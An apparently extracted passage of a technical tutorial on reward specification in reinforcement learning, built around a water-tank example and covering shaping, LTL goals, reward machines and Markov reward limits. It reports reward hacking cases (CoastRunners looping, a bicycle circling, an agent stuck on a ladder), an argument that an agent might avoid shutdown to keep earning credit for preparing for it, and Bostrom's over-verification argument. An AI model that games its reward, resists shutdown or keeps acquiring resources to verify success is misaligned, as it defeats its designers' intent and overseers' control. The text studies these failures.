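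Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and nobody writes the reward by hand. In the popular method they examined, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner earns more reward the higher D is. But several formulas have this property, and they differ in sign:

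| Reward | Sign | Built-in bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | survival bonus |
| log D | never positive | step penalty |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | step penalty early in training |

The last formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training because the discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained learner from the expert. Learners then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

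Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the survival bonus with a small example that has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. A learner goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, and to s₂ again before going to the goal. The step back earns about 0 because the expert never takes it. Each step from s₁ to s₂ earns about 0.3, and the final step earns about 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the learner's detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with about 0.77 for the expert's route.

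Even a discriminator that has identified the wrong step can't deter the learner, because the lowest reward it can give is zero and the detour lets the learner collect 0.3 twice. The direct route would be better only if the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ were less than about 2% of the reward for the final step, and it is actually about 63%.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In a hopping-robot task, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent that copied the demonstrations directly. This task mostly requires staying upright, so rewarding the agent for each step it survives teaches it much of what it needs to do.

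The positive reward fails in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to touch a block in as few steps as possible, and in a second, it had to push one block next to another. With the positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to reproduce the demonstrated behavior.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator learn a reward for absorbing states, as it does for other states, instead of assuming that reward is zero. To make this possible, they added a marker to each state that shows whether it is absorbing. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, being finished then counts as expert behavior and earns reward. With this change and a more data-efficient learning algorithm, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

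### The bicycle and the boat

An agent rewarded for being near the goal can gain by hovering there. Rewards for progress can also fail if they count steps toward the goal but ignore steps away from it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

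In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes this description and reduces the problem to a row of places leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this until its total reward exceeds what it would get from any trip to the goal.

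The same thing would happen to a pump agent that earned a reward for each tenth the water rose and lost nothing when the water fell. If the agent could open a drain valve, it could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and refilling the tank.

The other well-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described on OpenAI's blog in 2016. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, summarize it. The agent was supposed to complete laps as quickly as possible, and as an incentive it received reward for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets again and again, without completing the lap. (Their summary also has the bicycle circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own words put the circles around the starting point.)

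Rewarding events rather than states isn't enough to prevent loops, because hitting a target is itself an event. The agent must also be unable to repeat the event for more reward.

### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

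F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The effect on the return becomes clear when we add up the extra rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Both γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. Over N steps, only γᴺΦ(sN) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task is endless, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(sN) approaches zero as N grows, leaving only Φ(s₀) subtracted from the return. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is the potential of its starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

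This removes the bicycle's incentive to circle. In Klassen's version of the row, the places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so going forward and back gives a total reward of -2, the same as without shaping.

Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to hover. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding an agent for the current level of Φ at every step with rewarding it for improvements in Φ. The reward that encouraged hovering rewarded the level. Suppose instead that the agent is rewarded for improvements, and that Φ is 1 when the water is just below the mark and 0 in every other state, including the full tank. From just below the mark, finishing now returns 10 + γ·0 − 1 = 9. Each minute of hovering returns γ − 1, which is slightly negative, and hovering for ever gives a discounted total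 of −1. Finishing is better by 10 for any γ below 1, the same margin as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards that doesn't have this form, other than multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some task. Other bonuses may be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about how that task works to check.

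The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but how fast the agent learns depends on the choice of potential Φ. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which would make learning easy. But a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore uses the agent's current estimate of the values as the potential.

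### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(sN) doesn't have time to shrink away. If the agent can choose where the episode ends, it can choose this term. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states that are both one step away:

| Terminal state | True reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
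| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should go to g₂. But with shaping it prefers g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every designer uses a higher γ.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward for the final step to zero. That only moves the problem back by one step, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also choose. Setting the potential itself to zero wherever the episode ends solves the problem. The last extra reward is then −Φ(s), which cancels what the agent gained by reaching a state with high potential.

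Grześ also applies this rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. That is right if the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task. But if the learner bootstraps from the last state, as it should after a truncation, the designer should keep that state's potential, because the learner's estimate of the state's value is already lower by Φ(s′) and the γΦ(s′) in the extra reward offsets this. So correct shaping also requires distinguishing termination from truncation.

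Without discounting (γ = 1), Klassen's statement of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the absorbing state. The tank example shows what can go wrong when some policy never does. Let the potential be the water level in tenths, except that the full tank has a potential of 0 because it is terminal. Filling the tank earns a true reward of 1.

- An agent that fills the tank gains 9 on the way up, loses 9 at the last step and earns its reward of 1, for a total of 1.
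- An agent that stops at nine tenths and hovers there gains 9 and never has to give it back.

The hovering agent keeps all 9 units of potential when γ = 1, but with any discount it would lose a little each minute until it had given all of it back.

The designer can avoid this by setting the potential to minus the number of tenths still missing, which is −10 for an empty tank and 0 for a full one. Filling the tank now returns 11, and hovering at nine tenths returns 9. Ng and colleagues used a similar potential for an agent crossing a grid with a reward of −1 per move. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so they divided the remaining distance by 0.8 and negated it. This potential is zero at the goal and roughly equal to the true value everywhere else.

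The same formula shows why adding a constant c to every reward is safe in an endless task. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), then F is always c. In a task that ends, the terminal state needs a potential of 0, so to keep the shift safe, we must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c to the last step's reward. This is equivalent to adding c to the reward for the last step and for every later step in the absorbing state.

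### When a means earns a reward of its own

Marklund and colleagues constructed a task in which a modest reward for a useful step toward the real goal leads to the worst possible policy, even though the reward for the goal itself is large.

The task has three states and never ends:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so it usually spends a long time here.
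- **The means** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay here or move on to the end.
- **The end** has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

In the tank example, the common state is the long wait until the household needs water. The means is priming the pump, which uses electricity, and the end is filling the tank. The designer wants the highest average reward. The best policy always moves on to the next state, while the worst goes to the means and stays there, which gives an average reward of −1.

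Suppose M = 100, ε = 0.01, and the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of M/20 = 5 instead of −1. Under this mistaken reward, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03 because the agent spends about 98% of its time in the common state. The agent therefore stays at the means forever. Under the correct reward, it averages −1 per step, whereas always moving on would have averaged about 0.97.

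The extended version by Marklund and colleagues (2025) gives the exact condition for this failure. If the common state still has a reward of 0, the agent stays at the means whenever the reward there is positive and above εM/(1 + ε). With these numbers, the threshold is about 0.99, or about 1% of the reward for the end.

The paper's main theorem describes the mistake more generally. A reward function *conflates* the true reward r with V, the value of each state under the best policy, to degree β if it is equivalent to (1 − β)r + βV. However small β is, the best policy for the conflated reward stays at the means forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. According to the proof, M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are enough. For β = 0.1, that means M above 900 and ε below about 0.033.

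A conflated reward can arise without anyone making an obvious error. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. The tank's owner may prefer a clip that ends with a primed pump to one that ends with a dry pump, because the primed pump will soon deliver water. The learned function then rewards the primed pump itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state task, the agent then gets stuck even if M is only slightly above 1.

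V is also the ideal potential, so it can be ruinous or helpful depending on how the designer uses it. If the agent receives V at every step, it can stay in a promising state and collect that state's value forever. If it receives only the change in V from one step to the next, it loses that value when it leaves the state or, with discounting, gradually while it stays.

The theorem covers only this one example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold in real systems. They expect the problem wherever two conditions hold:

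- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

A goal that ends the episode is an extreme case of the first condition, because the agent can visit it only once. Marklund and colleagues find an example in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on this game in 2018, using a reward function learned from people. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent stays on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory well, but the evidence is a video of one game, not a controlled test.

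They also apply the argument to switching an agent off. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step toward shutdown. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting that credit. It avoids shutdown even though shutdown is its goal, because preparing for it earns more reward than doing it. This differs from the usual argument, which is that an agent resists shutdown because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off.

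### How people specify an end state

People might avoid these mistakes if they described the desired end state instead of assigning rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared the two methods in a small study of fifteen people who were not AI experts. Participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they had to write a specification that would produce the same behavior. For a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for exiting the task while holding the suitcase. Rani and colleagues then computed the highest-scoring behavior under each table and compared it with the video.

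Goals were expected to be easier than rewards, but only about 18% of the goals were correct, compared with about 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end of the video. No final state could satisfy such a goal, because the robot can't both hold the suitcase and have put it down.

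Two follow-up studies suggest that much of the gap came from the way the task was presented:

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, one task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Another 15 participants did the reverse task, picking the video that matched a given specification. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Yet in the main study, about 87% of participants found goals easier to specify. Participants also rated rewards as significantly more demanding and took about 80% longer to write them. Rani and colleagues conclude that people can use the two methods about equally well but strongly prefer goals. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

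The study also couldn't test for the failures of the bicycle and the boat because, as Rani and colleagues note, agents in its tasks can't get stuck in loops. Participants could therefore give points for holding the suitcase without creating an agent that holds it forever. A reward that counted as correct in the study might fail in a task where the agent can repeat or prolong the rewarded step. Participants who listed an intermediate fact as a goal confused means and ends in the same way, but their mistake shows up at once because the goal is impossible to achieve. Those participants meant that the robot should have held the suitcase at some point, which is a condition on the task's history, not its final state.

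## Which goals can be declared complete at a definite moment?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for conditions on a task's history, such as the condition that the robot holds the suitcase at some point along the way. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. Its operators include ◇ ("eventually", often written F), □ ("always", often written G), X ("at the next step") and U ("until").

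If a goal is written in LTL, an agent can truthfully declare it complete only when the finite history it has seen is enough to make the formula true, whatever happens next.

### What a finite history can settle

A finite history *confirms* a formula if the formula is true of every possible continuation, and *refutes* it if the formula is false of every possible continuation. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a hierarchy of formulas by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli that captures this difference. These are its main classes, applied to the tank:

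| Goal | Formula | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full at the next step | X*full* | yes | yes | finitary |
| Eventually full | ◇*full* | yes | no | guarantee |
| Always full | □*full* | no | yes | safety |
| Eventually full for good | ◇□*full* | no | no | persistence |
| Full again and again | □◇*full* | no | no | recurrence |

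The reach goal ◇*full* is confirmed in the first minute that the tank is full. No history can refute it, because a tank that has been empty for a year may still fill tomorrow. One minute below the mark refutes the maintenance goal □*full*, but even a perfect year doesn't confirm it. After such a year, an agent can truthfully report only that the tank has been full so far.

If the goal is for the tank to eventually stay full forever, the agent can never report success or failure. A tank that has been full since nine may lose water at ten, and the agent may then refill it and keep it full forever. *Full again and again* is a weaker goal, which the agent also meets if the household empties the tank every day and the agent refills it every night. The agent can never report success or failure on this goal either, because the outcome always depends on what happens later.

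Yang and colleagues give three standard reinforcement learning test problems that fall into different classes: driving a car up a hill is ◇*goal*, balancing a pole on a cart is □*up*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is ◇□*up*. Only the hill problem has a moment when the agent has permanently succeeded.

The deadline goal, *have the tank full at noon*, is finitary. If noon is 360 steps away, we can write the goal as *full* with 360 Xs in front of it, and the history up to noon determines whether the goal is met.

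We can write "run the pump until the tank is full" as *on* U *full*. This formula requires the tank to become full at some point and the pump to stay on until then, but it doesn't require the pump to stop. An owner who wants the pump to stay off afterwards needs the longer formula *on* U (*full* ∧ □¬*on*). No finite history can confirm the longer formula, so the agent can truthfully report that it has filled the tank, but not that it will never run the pump again.

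These verdicts allow for any continuation, however unlikely. An agent that knows more about the tank can sometimes conclude more. If it knows that nobody can draw water and the tank doesn't leak, a single minute with the tank full is enough to conclude that it will stay full. If it finds a hole in the bottom, it can conclude that the tank will never be full (□¬*full*), the belief that allows Cohen and Levesque's agent to give up.

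### What changes when the episode has a last step

In an episode with a last step, every one of these goals has a verdict by the end. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, define two operators for goals in such episodes. For a condition p and an episode that ends at step t:

- **achieve p** is satisfied if p is true at some step i ≤ t.
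- **conquer p** is satisfied if there is a step i ≤ t such that p is true at every step from i to t.

These correspond to ◇p and ◇□p, but having a last step weakens *conquer*. We can always choose i = t, so *conquer full* is satisfied whenever the tank is full at the last step, even if it was empty until then. *Full again and again* reduces to the same condition, because no step follows the last one and the tank must therefore be full at that step. Both goals thus become the deadline goal. A fixed-length test that only checks whether the agent satisfied *conquer full* can't distinguish an agent that kept the tank full all morning from one that filled it just before noon.

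Under *achieve full*, the episode ends as soon as the tank is full, but under *conquer full*, the agent has to wait for the time limit because the tank could still lose water.

Berducci and colleagues use the same basic reward for *achieve* and *conquer*, which is 1 for every step that leads to a state where p is true. Under *achieve*, the agent can earn this only once, so maximizing the expected return also maximizes the probability of success. Under *conquer*, the agent keeps earning rewards until the time limit, which encourages it to fill the tank early and keep it full. Berducci and colleagues intend this, but the reward doesn't quite match the operator. In an episode of 360 minutes, an agent that fills the tank in ten minutes and lets the level drop in the last minute earns 350 and fails, while an agent that has the tank full only in the last minute earns 1 and succeeds. The mismatch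 doesn't matter if the agent can keep the tank full, but it does if the agent has to choose between more full minutes and a better chance of being full at the end.

### Asking one success detector different questions

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, separate what counts as success from when it should occur. The designer supplies a detector that gives the probability of an event, such as the tank being full, in each state. The designer then chooses one of three queries:

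- **ALL:** the event should happen at every step.
- **AT:** the event should happen at one stated step.
- **ANY:** the event should happen at least once before the episode ends.

Suppose two policies produce these probabilities over three minutes, and the events are independent given the states, as in Fu and colleagues' model:

| Policy | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | ALL | AT minute 3 | ANY |
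|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The ALL column is the product of the three probabilities, so it is low if the probability for any minute is low. The ANY column is 1 minus the probability that the event never happens, so a high probability in one minute is enough to make it high. The steady policy is better under ALL, and the late policy is better under the other two.

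ALL fits the usual form of reinforcement learning, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the event's probability. ANY needs a different calculation. If pₜ is the probability of the event at step t, the probability Pₜ that it happens at t or later is

Pₜ = pₜ + (1 − pₜ)Pₜ₊₁.

Fu and colleagues tested ALL and ANY with the same detector on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. The block's closest distance to the target averaged 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL, while its average distance over the episode was slightly lower with ALL (0.59) than with ANY (0.61). The theory predicts this pattern, but there were only five trials, and the closest distances varied by about 0.2. A second task, with a running robot, is hard to interpret because the closest distance reported for ALL (2.01) is larger than the average distance (1.33).

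The queries only specify what should happen up to the event. Fu and colleagues note that an agent following the policy they derive for ANY always tries to make the event happen in the future, even if it has already happened. They call this a *seeking* policy. It does no harm if the episode ends at the first success. But if the episode continues and somebody drains the tank at ten, a seeking agent will fill it again, although it completed *fill the tank* at nine. A non-seeking policy would have to track the probability that the event has already happened. Even then, the objective would not depend on what the agent does after success, so it would give the agent no reason to switch off the pump.

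### Giving the task a memory

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps track of how far a task has progressed and issues the rewards. Suppose the owner asks the agent to fill the tank, then drain it, then keep it dry. To build the machine, the designer first chooses the facts that matter, here *full* and *dry*. Next, the designer gives the machine a state for each stage of the task, plus one for failure. Finally, the designer specifies which facts move the machine from one state to another and what reward comes with each move:

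| Machine state | Condition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: not yet filled | *full* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: filled, not yet drained | *dry* | u₂ | 1 |
| u₂: drained | *dry* | u₂ | 1 |
| u₂: drained | not *dry* | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃: failed | – | the episode ends | – |

If no condition applies, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0.

Say the tank is dry at 6:00 and the machine is in u₀, where a dry tank earns nothing. At 6:10 the tank is full and the machine moves to u₁. The agent opens the drain, and when the tank is dry at 6:20, the machine moves to u₂. From then on, every dry minute earns 1, until water gets in and the machine moves to u₃.

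The machine has no state for success, because no finite history can confirm that the tank will always stay dry. If a dry hour is enough for the owner, the designer can replace u₂ with a chain of states that counts sixty dry minutes and ends in success.

A reward that depends only on the tank's present state and the agent's action can't express this task. The tank is in the same state at 6:20 as at six, so in an endless, discounted run, the best return the agent can get is the same at both times. If leaving the tank dry is best at 6:20, it is just as good at six, and the agent has no need to fill it. If filling the tank is best at six, it is also best at 6:20, and the agent may as well fill and drain it forever. So no such reward can make filling and draining the tank once better than both never filling it and repeating the cycle forever.

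Researchers call a reward that depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state) a *Markov reward*. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) argue that Markov rewards don't suit tasks whose steps must happen in order, or patrols that must cover an area within a time limit. They track progress with automata that they call *terminally accepting*, which means that once the automaton reaches success, it can't leave it. The agent gets a single reward for reaching success, so its expected return is proportional to its probability of success. "Fill the tank, then drain it" fits this restriction. Adding "then keep it dry" without a time limit doesn't, because water could get in at any time.

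If the agent sees the machine's state as well as the tank's, the reward is Markov again. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use this to train agents directly from reward machines, without a separate reward function or a hand-built program that checks the facts. Their method has two phases:

1. From a fixed set of labeled recordings, the system learns to recognize each basic fact, such as whether a robot is holding the red block. It also learns to estimate how close the robot is to making each fact true or false.
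2. Given a reward machine, the agent practices in the environment. After each step, the system judges which facts are true, updates the machine and reads off the reward, from which the agent learns.

The system uses estimates of closeness because random exploration rarely makes a fact like "the block is picked up" true. It combines the estimates into a potential for reward shaping. For the two facts in the tank task, it would need four estimates, one each for *full*, not *full*, *dry* and not *dry*. It could then reuse them for any other machine built from those facts.

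Li and colleagues found that 350 labeled recordings were enough to train a simulated robot arm in complex behaviors, including some that never appeared in the recordings. Methods that didn't break tasks down into basic facts failed. However, the agent learns from its own judgment of the facts. If it mistakes a half-full tank for a full one, the machine moves to u₁, and the agent starts draining the tank before it is full.

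### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The dry tank is an example of a general limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express every task. They considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that policies produce. Under each definition, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. One such combination is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies are always going north, south, east or west, but no Markov reward on the agent's position makes all four better than every other policy.

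Another of their examples, adapted to the tank, needs only two states. Every morning and every evening, the agent fills the tank with pump A or pump B. To spread the wear, the owner wants it to use a different pump in the evening than in the morning. The policies AB and BA are acceptable, but AA and BB are not.

Let m be the reward for the morning and e the reward for the evening. Over one day, with a discount of γ between the two, the policies earn:

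- AB: m(A) + γe(B)
- BA: m(B) + γe(A)
- AA: m(A) + γe(A)
- BB: m(B) + γe(B)

The returns of AB and BA add up to m(A) + m(B) + γe(A) + γe(B), and so do those of AA and BB. If the acceptable policies, AB and BA, both had higher returns than AA and BB, the first sum would be larger. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Repeating the day forever multiplies all four returns by the same positive number, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

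Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable Markov reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. This suggests that the failures aren't limited to carefully constructed examples, though random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about.

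Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. Abel and Dabney are among the co-authors, so the paper clarifies the earlier result more than it disputes it. The hypothesis in the title, from Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

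- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
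- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. They already guarantee a reward of some kind, but one that may depend on the entire history. The fifth condition makes the reward Markov. If u is the utility of a history, and h is what follows the step t, then

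u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is White's scheme from earlier, in which every transition has its own discount. In this scheme, a goal is complete at step t if γ(t) is 0, which means the designer doesn't care what happens after that step.

The two pumps violate the fifth condition. In the evening, the owner prefers whichever pump didn't run that morning. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but can't reverse it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* finds the same fault in Abel and colleagues' original version of this counterexample. Another of their counterexamples fails because its two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies therefore produce identical histories, and a goal defined over histories can't rank one above the other.

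The pump example is easy to fix. If the state includes the last pump used, the designer can reward the agent for switching. A reward machine likewise records the history needed for the dry tank. So when a goal depends on the past, the designer needs to check whether the state contains enough of the history.

Adding memory doesn't help with goals that violate the other conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal that limits an expected quantity, such as pumping as much water as possible while keeping expected electricity use under a cap, can violate independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that rewards also can't encode a goal if two of its outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, or if its values have no common measure.

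### Which of these goals can an agent reliably learn?

Even if a designer can express a goal as a formula, an agent may not be able to learn it reliably. Suppose a learning algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. Suppose also that the number of practice steps it needs may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee this in every environment, for any ε and δ, if and only if the formula is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is satisfied.

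This excludes even ◇*full*, which a finite history can confirm. To see why, suppose the agent has two valves. One lets water into the tank and the other bursts the tank for good, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Both valves are stiff, so each attempt to open one succeeds with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent can practice as often as it likes and start again with an intact tank, but until it has seen a valve open, it can only guess which one fills the tank.

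After N attempts, the chance that the agent has seen a valve open is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a failure probability of δ, it needs at least

N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. With δ = 0.1, that is about 160 attempts if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of attempts is certain to be enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Without one, an agent that keeps trying the same valve will, with probability 1, eventually fill the tank if it chose the right valve and burst it if it chose the wrong one, however small p is. A wrong guess therefore lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0. If the tank must be full within an hour and p is one in a million, an agent trying the right valve succeeds only about 0.006% of the time, so a wrong guess makes almost no difference. If p is large enough for the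 choice to matter, in practice the agent will soon see a valve open.

The two-valve example also rules out a guarantee for the safety goal of never bursting the tank. Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. They also tested several existing algorithms on a similar problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the practice needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The theorem rules out only guarantees that cover every possible environment, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular one.

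Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the logic. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a random deadline. "Eventually full" means "full before the deadline", and "always full" means "full until the deadline". A 1% chance of the deadline arriving each minute is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, read as the probability of continuing.

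The drawback is that the random deadline may change which policy the agent prefers. Suppose a slow pump is certain to fill the tank in 200 minutes, while a fast one fills it in 10 minutes with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks, leaving the tank empty forever. Under ordinary LTL, the slow pump is better because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the fast pump. With the random deadline, the fast pump is better because it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45, compared with 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, for the slow pump.

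For maintenance goals, the random deadline can be an improvement on ordinary LTL. If the supply fails with probability 0.001 each minute whatever the agent does, the probability that the tank is *always* full is zero for every policy. Under ordinary LTL, a careful agent therefore scores no better than one that never switches on the pump. With the random deadline, an agent that starts with a full tank and keeps it full unless the supply fails succeeds about 91% of the time.

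Other methods relax LTL with an adjustable parameter and recover the original meaning as the parameter approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that agents can learn these relaxed goals with guarantees at any fixed setting. But the setting at which the best policy for the relaxed goal is also best for the original one depends on the environment. In the pump example, the slow pump becomes the better choice once the discount factor exceeds about 0.996. If the slow pump took 2,000 minutes to fill the tank, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.9997. An agent that doesn't know how the pumps behave can't tell how close to 1 the discount factor must be.

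The 2025 paper on average-reward learning covers omega-regular objectives, a family of goals that includes every LTL formula. Its method optimizes the average directly, so there is no discount factor to set. Yang and colleagues point out that average-reward problems also lack guarantees unless the designer assumes more about the environment. A small assumption can be enough. For example, if an agent knows that each attempt on a valve works with a probability of at least 0.001, it can stop practicing after about 1,600 attempts and be 90% sure of choosing the right valve.

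## Why might an agent keep working on a goal it has already achieved?

The goal *fill the tank* is achieved for good as soon as the tank is full, but the agent knows the level only from a gauge, which may be wrong. It can therefore be almost sure that it has succeeded, but never completely sure. If it cares only about its probability of success, the remaining doubt gives it a reason to pump longer or check the level again. Over-verification is this continued effort to raise an already high probability of success. Some writers on AI risk argue that a powerful agent might never stop doing this.

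### The paperclips and the broom

An agent might keep working because it can't be certain that it has achieved its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can't exclude the possibility that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. Bostrom concludes that it may always expect more from continuing than from stopping, so it keeps building infrastructure. Limiting the number of paperclips therefore may not prevent the disaster in his better-known example, where an AI told to make as many as possible uses up everything within its reach. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarizes the argument for an AI that wants only ten paperclips. In an earlier version with 32 paperclips, Bostrom included the condition that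 the extra work has no relevant downside for the agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) imagines that Mickey programmed the broom to predict how well each available action would score and pick the best one it can find in the time it has. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, which Soares adapted into slides from a talk by Yudkowsky, gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

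To get the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If P is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, this is

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

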